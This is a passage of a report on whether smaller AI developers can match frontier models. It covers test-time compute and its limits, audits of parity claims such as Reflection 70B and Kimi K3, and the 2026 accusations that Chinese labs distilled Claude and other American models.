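| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 81.8 |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 82.5 |

On the 2026 AIME it scored 94.3%, or 97.1% with extra test-time compute. It also passed 96.1% of the programming problems from LeetCode contests held in April and May 2026. Xu and colleagues describe this rate as comparable to those of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

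Test-time compute added only about three or four points to these mathematics scores. Most of the ability came from post-training. Weibo started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, fine-tuned it on many solutions from stronger teacher models, and then trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science. The model still trails larger ones on GPQA Diamond, which requires more scientific knowledge. Xu and colleagues suggest that a few billion parameters can be enough for reasoning, but that broad knowledge needs many more.

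QED-Nano, a 4B model that writes olympiad proofs, gained more from extra compute. Qu, Setlur and colleagues trained it to work in rounds (*QED-Nano*, 2026). It reasons for a while, writes a short summary of its progress, and starts the next round from the problem and the summary. This lets it use up to 2 million tokens on one problem without holding them all in its context. Its score on IMO-ProofBench rose from 40% to 57%, close to the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

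QED-Nano also depended on larger models. It learned to write proofs from 7,500 examples generated by the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Math-V2, and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the marking schemes for its reinforcement learning. It also isn't especially compute-efficient at its full budget. The 4B model uses about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to generate two million tokens, enough for Kimi K3.1 Pro to write 77,000 tokens.

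### Finding the right answer among many

Hariri and colleagues measured how far a verifier's choices fall short of pass@80 on 186 recent competition problems. The verifier had no access to the answers:

| Model | At least one correct attempt | Verifier's choice correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 94.6% | 86.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort | 72.6% | 58.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 91.9% | 75.8% |
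| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 93.5% | 81.7% |

On between 8% and 16% of the problems, a correct solution was there and the verifier passed it over.

Extra attempts can lower accuracy if the method of choosing among them is poor. In another test, Hariri and colleagues picked the attempt whose words were, on average, most probable according to the model. Accuracy fell from 75.6% with one attempt to 65.8% with 80, even though the attempts included a correct one for 91.7% of the problems. A majority vote over the same attempts reached 78.3%.

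Liu and colleagues give examples of errors by process reward models. In one, the problem was to find the length of a shorter side of a right-angled triangle with a hypotenuse of 10. The model solving it mixed up the two sides and answered 10. The process reward model gave the mistaken equation 0.90 out of 1 and the final answer 0.99. In another example, it gave only 0.46 to the correct simplification of √242 as 11√2.

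These errors matter less for code and formal proofs, which an ordinary program can check, than for the many tasks that have no such check. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) tried several ways of combining up to 64 answers from small models. On open-ended questions, where a judge marked the answers out of 10, the gain never exceeded 0.30 points. In mathematics, the same approach raised one model's score from 59% to 74% and another's from 23% to 52%.

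Extra compute has similarly mixed effects on models that interpret pictures. According to *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (2026), a 4B model given about nine seconds per question matched or beat a 32B model on some tests of visual reasoning. Extra compute made models worse on tests that only required recognizing what was in the picture.

Even a perfect verifier cannot select a correct answer if the model never produces one. Hariri and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b, running at high effort, 80 attempts at each of 3,600 graduate-level questions, and it never answered 650 of them (18%) correctly. Average accuracy ranged from 21% in aquaculture to 77% in mathematics.

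### Facts the model never learned

Longer reasoning helps a model draw conclusions from what it knows, but it helps much less with recalling obscure facts. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions without letting them look anything up. They varied how long each model reasoned and counted correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

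For most models, more reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its scores barely changed. Some models gave many more wrong answers. For gpt-oss-20b, the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. In one case, its reasoning began by dating an award to "maybe" 2005, then added invented supporting details, and ended by giving the wrong year with fairly high confidence.

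Voting among 15 sampled answers instead of using one left accuracy about the same for most models. It did reduce wrong answers, mainly because the models declined to answer more often.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit for facts that cannot be worked out from anything else. Let *I* be the number of bits of information that a trained model holds about the right answer. Reasoning and resampling only process what is already in the model, so they cannot increase *I*. If there are *m* equally likely answers, the chance of being right is at most

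(*I* + 1) / log₂ *m*.

For a person's birthday, *m* is 365 and log₂ *m* is about 8.5. To be right half the time, a model needs at least 3.3 bits of information about that particular birthday, however long it reasons.

The limit restricts small models more because they tend to know less. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 improved from 20.1% to 41.4% when it reasoned briefly, but Qwen3-8B scored 3.8% without reasoning and 3.3% with it.

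A search tool gets around the limit by supplying new information. On a set of difficult research questions, GPT-5 mini with a search tool raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% as it used more compute, and its wrong answers fell from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens did not improve accuracy. A small team can therefore make up for some of its model's missing knowledge, if the model can search well.

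### How cheap training can remove the benefit

A team can also train away its model's ability to use extra compute. In reinforcement learning, long attempts are expensive, so developers usually cut them off at a fixed length. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, examined what this does to small models. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per attempt, then tested it on two years of AIME problems with various limits:

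| Tokens allowed per answer | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% |

The training raised the model's score by 41 points at 8,000 tokens but lowered it by 22 points at 64,000, so testing only at 8,000 would miss the loss. A tighter limit of 4,000 tokens made the reversal larger, with a gain of 34.8 points at 4,000 tokens and a loss of 30.2 at 64,000. All 18 mathematics training runs, on models from three families, showed the same pattern.

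This probably happened because attempts cut off before reaching an answer earned no reward, so training discouraged long reasoning. Forcing the trained model to keep reasoning did not restore the lost accuracy. Zavidnyi and colleagues tried several changes to the training method, but none kept both the full gain at short lengths and the original accuracy at long ones.

On a programming test, the model trained with the 8,000-token limit scored only one point below the original at the largest budget, and its answers averaged 8,300 tokens instead of 38,300. That trade would suit a company with many customers, but a person with one very hard problem would do better with the original model.

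### Comparing and repeating results

A score from repeated attempts reflects the whole system, including the prompt, sampling settings, verifier, stopping rule and budget. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, generated over 30 billion tokens with eight open models and found no strategy that was best in every case. A small developer therefore has to find out what works for its own model and task, which also uses compute.

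Hariri and colleagues want researchers to report every part of the system and to count the verifier's compute. Even then, a second run may produce different output. When two next words are almost equally likely, a small change in numerical precision or in how the computer groups requests can change which one the model picks, and that can alter everything that follows. This can happen even when the software always picks the most probable word.

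Replaying a run exactly is different from getting a statistically compatible score from a fresh run. Fixing the random seed can help with an exact replay, but it doesn't show how much the score would vary across fresh runs. The Llama 1B model's score on the AIME, for example, fell from 16.7% to 10.0%, a difference of two problems that may have been due to chance.

### Who can afford it

If a rented H100 chip costs $2 an hour and generates 1,000 tokens a second with a 4B model, the 2 million tokens that QED-Nano can use on one proof would cost $1.11. A hobbyist can easily afford that for a problem they care about. A service that used as many tokens on each of a million questions a day would pay $1.1 million a day, compared with about $560 at 1,000 tokens per answer. The method therefore suits someone with a few hard questions and a reliable way to check the answers, but is of little use to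 a start-up trying to match a large company's quality of service for millions of customers.

Larger models can use the same methods. In tests by Liu and colleagues, extra compute raised a 7B Qwen model from 76.8% to 91.0% on MATH-500 and a 72B model from 83.8% to 91.8%. The gap between them shrank from 7 points to less than 1. Strong models have little left to gain on MATH-500, so the narrower gap may not mean that the smaller model is catching up.

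Large models still have plenty of room to improve on harder problems. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a large open model from NVIDIA that makes 128 initial attempts at each proof, then checks and refines them. It scored 82.3% on the advanced problems in IMO-ProofBench, compared with QED-Nano's 57% on the benchmark. *h1* (2026) shows that leading closed models can reach state-of-the-art results in theorem proving just by working on a proof for longer. In that study, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 problems on the FATE-X benchmark at $38 per problem. An individual could also afford this, but would have to buy access from OpenAI.

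## Checking claims to match frontier models

Vicuna's developers claimed that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality, based on scores given by GPT-4. Most later claims to match leading models rely instead on benchmarks with known answers. Benchmark scores can still mislead, and the errors tend to favour whoever ran the test. Outsiders have closely checked three sets of claims, made by a pair of start-ups, several small research groups, and a company with one of the world's largest models.

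### Reflection 70B

In early September 2024 Matt Shumer, who ran a small New York start-up called HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as "the world's top open-source model". According to VentureBeat (2024), Shumer said it was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuned to check its own answers for mistakes before giving them. Another start-up, Glaive AI, had generated the training data. Shumer told VentureBeat the team had trained five versions in three weeks. He also said the model could compete with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4, according to The Decoder (2024). If he was right, two small companies had caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI in less than a month, starting from free weights.

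Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, tried the published weights within about a day. On MMLU, the weights scored the same as the older Llama 3 70B and well below Llama 3.1 70B, the model Shumer said he had improved. Shumer replied that something had gone wrong when his team uploaded the weights, and gave Artificial Analysis access to a private version over the internet. That version did well, though not as well as Shumer had claimed, and Artificial Analysis could not tell which model was producing the answers. Some users suspected it was Anthropic's Claude, because the answers sometimes seemed to mention Claude. Glaive's founder, Sahil Chaudhary, who ran the service, denied this.

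Shumer apologised on 10 September. About three weeks later Chaudhary published an account of what had happened, along with weights, training data and code. VentureBeat (2024) printed the old and new scores:

| Benchmark | Claimed in September | Chaudhary's later score |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| GPQA (doctoral-level science) | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 91.0% | 89.0% |
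| MATH (competition problems) | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.1% | 87.6% |

Chaudhary blamed the inflated mathematics scores on a bug in the evaluation code, which mishandled responses from an outside service. He admitted that he and Shumer had not checked whether people could download and run the model, and that they should not have called it the best open model. He also said the model was weak at creative writing and general conversation, which the announcement had not mentioned.

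His new scores are much closer to the original claim than those from the first outside test, but he was one of the people whose work was in question. He said he had reproduced all but two of the original scores. Yuchen Jin, whose company had worked to host the model, replied that at least four had changed. Another critic pointed out that a month was long enough to train a new model that behaved like the private one. Shumer accepted that Reflection 70B had not achieved the results he first reported.

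The affair moved quickly because Shumer had published weights, which anyone could run to check the announcement. A tester who can only query a private model over the internet can measure how good the answers are, but has to trust the developer about what produced them.

### Small reasoning models and a 30-question exam

In 2025, many small research groups applied reinforcement learning to the smallest model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and reported large gains on the AIME. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* found that most of those gains disappeared on re-testing. Chance explains much of the difference between the reported and re-tested results.

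The AIME has 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points. A model with a 30% chance of solving each problem will solve nine on average, for a score of 30%, but in about one run out of six it will solve 12 or more and score at least 40%. If its developers run the exam five times and report the best result, they have a 58% chance of reporting 40% or better.

Real exams mix easy and hard problems, which makes scores somewhat steadier. In ten runs, DeepSeek's small model averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Averaging the ten runs reduces the likely error to about 1.5 points, and *A Sober Look* recommends at least ten runs for a test this small. Scores also vary with the hardware and testing software. Running the same model on five computing clusters changed its AIME score by up to 8 points, and a different model scored 22.2% with one common testing program and 17.7%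 with another.

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) re-tested some of the same models in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They averaged 32 runs and used the same limits, prompt type and answer checker throughout. The table compares their results on the 2024 AIME with the developers' own and with those from *A Sober Look*. ProRL is the unusually long training method that Liu, Diao and colleagues developed.

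| Model (1.5 billion parameters) | Developers | Tu and colleagues | *A Sober Look* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 30.9% | 29.7% |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 31.5% | 34.7% |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 38.5% | 37.0% |
| ProRL's model | 48.1% | 45.6% | not tested |

Open-RS3's reported gain over DeepSeek's model was about 18 points, but *A Sober Look* measured a gain of one point. DeepScaleR kept more than half of its reported gain. ProRL's model scored 2.5 points below its reported result on the 2024 exam and matched it on the 2025 exam. Two larger models also came close to their reported scores. AceReason-Nemotron-14B scored 77.3%, compared with a reported 78.6%, and DAPO-Qwen-32B scored 51.6%, compared with a reported 50.0%. Tu and colleagues caution that some developers had used a different measure or different settings, so a gap in the table doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake.

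### Unequal budgets

Tu and colleagues describe how some papers report pass@k (the chance of at least one success in k attempts) for the trained model while allowing the base model far fewer attempts. A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt has an 83% chance of at least one success in five. Comparing five attempts after training with one attempt before it would therefore show a gain of 53 percentage points even if training had no effect.

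Changing the token limit between tests can also make training look more effective than it was. If Zavidnyi and colleagues had allowed their 4B Qwen model 8,000 tokens per answer before training and 64,000 afterwards, the training would have appeared to add 47 points. With 64,000 tokens both times, the model's score fell by 22 points.

A model can also score higher on factual tests by refusing fewer questions. Tu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with DeepSeek's distilled version, which was trained on R1's solutions. The original left 2,492 questions unanswered and the distilled version left 76. On the questions that both answered, the original was right 17.4% of the time and the distilled version 17.5%. A count of correct answers would favour the distilled version because it answered more questions, even though distillation had not added to its factual knowledge.

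### Test questions in the training data

Contamination means that a model was trained on the test questions or close copies of them. Suppose a model can solve half of the new problems it sees, and 100 of the 500 problems in a test were in its training data. If it has memorized all 100 answers and solves half of the other 400 problems, it scores 60% instead of the 50% that reflects its real ability. An uncontaminated model that can solve 55% of new problems would wrongly appear weaker.

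Tu and colleagues repeated the test that Wu, Zhang and colleagues had used on Qwen, this time showing models the first 80% of each problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 58.0% of the MATH-500 problems but none of the 2025 AIME problems. The Qwen models were not consistently better than a small Llama model at completing questions about obscure facts, so they are not simply good at guessing how a sentence will end.

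A new exam is therefore a useful check. *A Sober Look* re-tested LIMR, a method that trains on a small selection of problems, and found that it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME from 20.7% to 30.7%. On the 2025 exam, the score fell from 8.7% to 7.8%. This can happen even if no one trained on the 2024 exam, because a team that keeps whichever settings do best on the same 30 problems will slowly fit its model to them.

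Gains from fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning traces held up much better on the new exam. OpenThinker, a 7B Qwen model trained this way, scored 30.5% on the 2024 exam and 26.0% on the 2025 one, compared with 12.3% and 7.3% for the model it started from. Among reinforcement learning projects, Open Reasoner Zero also kept its gains.

The choice of benchmarks can make a model look better than it is, as with OpenThinker2. It scored 53.0% on the 2024 AIME, more than 22 points above the first OpenThinker. But it did worse than the first version on three mathematics tests that its developers left out of their announcement, falling from 88.3% to 81.6% on MATH-500 and by 9 points on a set of olympiad problems.

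### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI pretrains its own very large models, so it is a small actor only compared with OpenAI and Anthropic. On 16 July 2026 it announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) lists its scores on 35 benchmarks beside those of its main rivals. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) reports that, on these scores, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12.

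Moonshot acknowledged in its announcement that K3 still trails Fable 5 and Sol overall and has a "noticeable gap in user experience". Fortune (2026) reported Moonshot's claim that K3 "substantially outperformed" Opus 4.8 and Sol as though it applied to the models in general. Moonshot was describing a single experiment, in which each model had up to 24 hours to speed up code for graphics chips on four tasks.

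The 35 benchmarks are a skewed sample. Twelve test image interpretation and another 12 test work as an agent, with tools or on office tasks. scaling01 points out that none covers cybersecurity, biology or very long documents, or seriously tests mathematics. The overall win rate depends on this mix. K3 beat Sol on six of the eight programming benchmarks but on none of the three for reasoning and knowledge, so Moonshot could have reported a win rate of 75% or zero by publishing only one of those groups. Three of the benchmarks were also Moonshot's own.

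Many of K3's wins are narrow. Five of its 19 wins over Sol and five of its 12 over Fable 5 are by less than one point. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, K3 scored 93.5% and Fable 5 scored 92.6%, a difference of about two questions.

The models also worked under different conditions. Moonshot usually ran K3 in its own scaffold or Anthropic's, ran Sol in OpenAI's, and took many rival scores from other companies' pages. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, K3 scored 91.2% with software that condensed its earlier work when the text became too long. Without that software it scored 90.4%, the same as the score listed for Sol. In at least one test, Opus 4.8 answered when Fable 5 refused a request, so the "Fable 5" score partly measured a weaker model.

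Outside testers still confirmed much of the claim. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 a score of 57 on its general index, third behind Fable 5 and Sol, and judged it comparable to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. This result is weaker than 30 wins out of 35 over Opus 4.8 would suggest, but it puts a model with downloadable weights level with one that Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier. Artificial Analysis (2026) also tested K3 on a private set of office tasks, which no developer could have trained on. K3 came second with a rating of 1,543, behind Fable 5 at 1,574.

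K3 did best at designing web pages. On Arena, a site where people compare two models' work without knowing which is which, it scored 1,679 to Fable 5's 1,631 and Sol's 1,618. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 48-point lead means voters would choose K3 over Fable 5 about 57% of the time. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that K3 also tied with Sol in Arena's broader ranking for text.

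The claim fails on subjects that Moonshot left out. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* cites Epoch AI's results on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems. K3 solved about 39%, while some American models solved close to 90%. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by British and American government institutes, found a similar gap in hacking:

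| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws turned into full control of the program | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through a simulated attack on a company network | step 17 of 32 | step 28.5 of 32 |

The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for this test, so ordinary customers would not get the same results. The institutes describe their assessment as preliminary and based on a small set of tests.

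K3 has more factual knowledge than Moonshot's previous model, K2.6, but it also guesses more often. On Artificial Analysis's test, K3 answered 46% of questions correctly, up from 33% for K2.6. When it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 51% of the time instead of declining, up from 39%. It therefore answered about 28% of all questions incorrectly, slightly more than the 26% for K2.6.

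In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, written three months before K3's release, Lambert (2026) expected roughly this pattern. He presumes that China's leading open developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than American companies do because they want to appear close behind. In his experience, their models are strong beyond benchmarks too, but they are less robust, for instance with long documents, and fall far behind on a few unusual tests that developers are less likely to prepare for. The measured lag therefore depends on whether the tests are public or private.

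### Closed developers and private versions

American companies have the same problems. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and changed several scores in the announcement during and after the launch. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of the page. Astra's listed hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The listed score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath's hardest level went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points and that it was correcting the figures to give its best estimates.

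OpenAI's older model, Sol, scored 11.5% instead of 5.5% on a cybersecurity test when it used a level of reasoning that customers could not buy. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's technical document on Astra did not give the number of questions in the hallucination test, which is needed to work out how much of a change in score is due to chance.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, show how much scaffolding can affect a score. The foundation that created the benchmark measured 99.9% when Astra had a particularly powerful set of tools and 63% with the standard set. Both numbers are correct, but comparing a rival's standard score with the 99.9% would measure the difference in tools as well as the difference between the models.

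Developers can also test a version that they never release to the public. In 2025, Meta faced accusations that it had published Llama 4 results from an internal version of the model. Meta denied this, but its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

A subtler way to gain on a public leaderboard is to test many private versions of a model and publish only the highest rating. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and chance shifts each rating with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will on average be about 15 points too high. Fable 5 and Sol were only 13 points apart on Arena's web design ranking. The inflation would fade if the leaderboard discarded the private votes and rated the chosen version afresh. Large companies can afford to test more versions than small ones, so this practice probably makes the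 leaders look further ahead than they are.

### What to ask of a claim of parity

A reader does not need to repeat the tests to judge a claim that one model matches another. Most of the errors above become visible once the developer or a tester supplies a few facts:

- **The exact version.** Outsiders should be able to use the same model that earned the score. For an open model this includes the company that hosts it. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis began to measure how much of a model's accuracy each host preserves.
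- **The number of questions and runs.** A lead of one or two questions, or a result from a single run of a short exam, is weak evidence.
- **The budget on both sides.** Each model should have had the same number of attempts, comparable token limits and equally good tools.
- **The age of the questions.** Scores count for more if the questions are private or newer than the model's training data.
- **The missing subjects.** A model that matches the frontier in programming may be far behind in mathematics, as K3 was.
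- **The rival's release date.** When Moonshot announced K3, Sol was a week old and Fable 5 about five weeks old. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra seven weeks later.

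## Distillation of American models by Chinese developers

American officials say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on answers from Claude Fable 5, one of the two models that still ranked above it. Moonshot is one of several Chinese companies accused in 2026 of copying American models on a large scale. Copying is the enhancement most likely to help followers more than leaders. If the accusations are right, the question is how much of these companies' progress came from copying rather than from their own work.

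### The accusations

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and just over 150,000, or about 1%, to DeepSeek.

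Anthropic says all three campaigns targeted Claude's strongest abilities, which were programming, using tools and working through long tasks as an agent. Moonshot also targeted data analysis, image interpretation and computer use. DeepSeek collected step-by-step reasoning and had Claude grade answers against a rubric to produce rewards for reinforcement learning. It also asked Claude for politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid such subjects. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours.

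OpenAI and Google also reported distillation that month. Google's example was much smaller, at 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. In April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, took up the complaint in a White House memo. He wrote that distilled models do not match the full capabilities of the originals but sell for less (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). In June, Anthropic told two senators that people linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had generated 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks (eWeek, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*).

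In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) formally accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models. The agencies describe distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. They think the Chinese government was probably aware of it, but do not say that the government directed it.

Two days later Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, with new figures for Claude. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists five of the seven laboratories it covers. The periods differ, so the last column gives a daily average:

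| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

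In two weeks of July, DeepSeek generated about 80 times as many exchanges as Anthropic had attributed to it in February. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*.

Only Anthropic holds the logs behind these numbers. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from the American think tank SCSP, describes the earlier counts as allegations by the provider, even though SCSP wants stronger protection against distillation. An exchange can be anything from a one-line question to hours of programming, and a company may collect answers that it never trains on.

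The agencies' advisory is more specific, but some of its dates do not fit. It lists the American models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before any of the listed Claude models existed, and two of the listed models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after mid-2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but they do not say so. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away. The advisory also mentions that MiniMax's staff used Claude to write and check the company's software, which is different from training a model on Claude's answers.

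The claim about K3 is plausible, but Fable 5 was only about five weeks old when Moonshot announced K3, so Moonshot could have used Fable 5's answers only in the last stages of K3's training.

### What Reuters found in Chinese documents

In November, Reuters reported on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, in a story AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). These documents are useful because they come from the Chinese side, and the researchers involved described their work openly.

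In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. An April 2025 Alibaba paper describes a more systematic process, in which GPT-4 and GPT-4o wrote training material in languages other than Chinese, and the team refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, and trained a smaller model to do the planning.

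A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team pays once for an American model's answer to a hard question and can then reuse the answer in training as often as it likes.

The documents show that distillation from American models has become ordinary practice in Chinese industry as well as in universities, but they do not prove the covert campaigns that Anthropic describes. The Shanghai dataset was about the size of those used in the cheap academic projects of 2023, and GPT-4o was far from the frontier by February 2026. Eight government agencies also encouraged distillation in a January 2026 policy for manufacturers, though Reuters found no government document telling companies to distil American models.

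The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

### Replies and the legal position

None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. China's Ministry of Commerce called them "groundless and legally unsound", as EconoTimes reports.

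Chinese officials had been more conciliatory in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned that some of the copying could amount to intellectual property theft. According to a US official who spoke to Reuters, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments.

The Chinese officials were right that distillation is standard. Anthropic itself says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, and the American agencies call the technique legitimate and useful. It isn't illegal in itself. The clearest legal objection is that OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competing models. Anthropic also says the three laboratories broke its regional restrictions, because it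 doesn't sell Claude commercially in China. It was still in dispute at Chengdu whether large-scale copying of answers is also theft of intellectual property.

American developers are in an awkward position to argue for a stricter rule. Fortune (2026) mentioned Anthropic's complaint alongside the $1.5 billion it agreed in 2025 to pay authors who had accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries to train its models. The settlement makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that learning from other people's output is morally wrong, though it has no bearing on whether Anthropic's counts are correct.

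### How much compute copying saves

Epoch AI has tried to estimate how much distillation helps a company with about a tenth of a leader's compute. The gap can be larger. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

The amount of compute that distillation saves depends heavily on the test. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, the gain on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, was as large as would be expected from several times the pretraining compute. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the equivalent was hundreds of times or more. A company that needs only one narrow skill can therefore save a very large amount of compute.

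Epoch AI relies on two looser comparisons for broad ability. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one of the methods its developers used, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models fall further behind on tests of factual recall.

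Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation cuts compute needs several-fold across a broad range of tasks, though probably by less than tenfold. If the saving is fourfold, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute would perform as if it had 40%.

Even that may overstate what an outsider can do. When OpenAI trains a mini model, it owns the teacher and can train the student on the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next word. A customer who buys answers usually sees only the words the teacher produced, which is much less information per answer.

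The amount of data is unlikely to be the obstacle. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into its smaller models.

For MiniMax, Epoch AI assumes at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, and takes from Nathan Lambert a guess of 10,000 tokens per exchange:

10 million × 10,000 = 100 billion tokens.

That is 25 times as much as DeepSeek used, and Lambert thinks it could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. At the same length per exchange, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic first attributed to DeepSeek would come to 1.5 billion tokens, and Alibaba's 151 million to 1.5 trillion, which is in the range of a pretraining dataset. But nobody outside Anthropic knows how long the exchanges were, and much of the text in a long programming session is the customer's own code.

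### What a student cannot copy

A company with 100 billion tokens of Claude's output still has to do its own reinforcement learning. DeepSeek found that a 32B model improved more on contest mathematics when trained on R1's outputs than when trained with reinforcement learning, but the ability to complete long agentic tasks is harder to copy.

The teacher's examples show what the teacher did in the situations it reached. A student makes different mistakes, so it ends up in situations the examples don't cover. Suppose it picks a good next step 99% of the time but can't recover from a bad one. It will finish a 5-step task 95% of the time and a 100-step task only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). In reinforcement learning, the student works from the situations it reaches itself, including the bad ones, and is rewarded when it recovers.

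Reinforcement learning requires more than a teacher model's answers. The developer needs thousands of practice environments, such as software projects with tests that show whether a repair worked, and enough chips to run the student model through them repeatedly. Epoch AI, following Lambert, expects companies with less compute to have to build all this themselves, but a teacher model can help with some of it. Anthropic says that the Chinese laboratories collected tasks for reinforcement learning as well as finished answers, and that DeepSeek was using Claude as a grader. Developers can therefore combine copying with reinforcement learning, and counting exchanges cannot separate the effects of the two.

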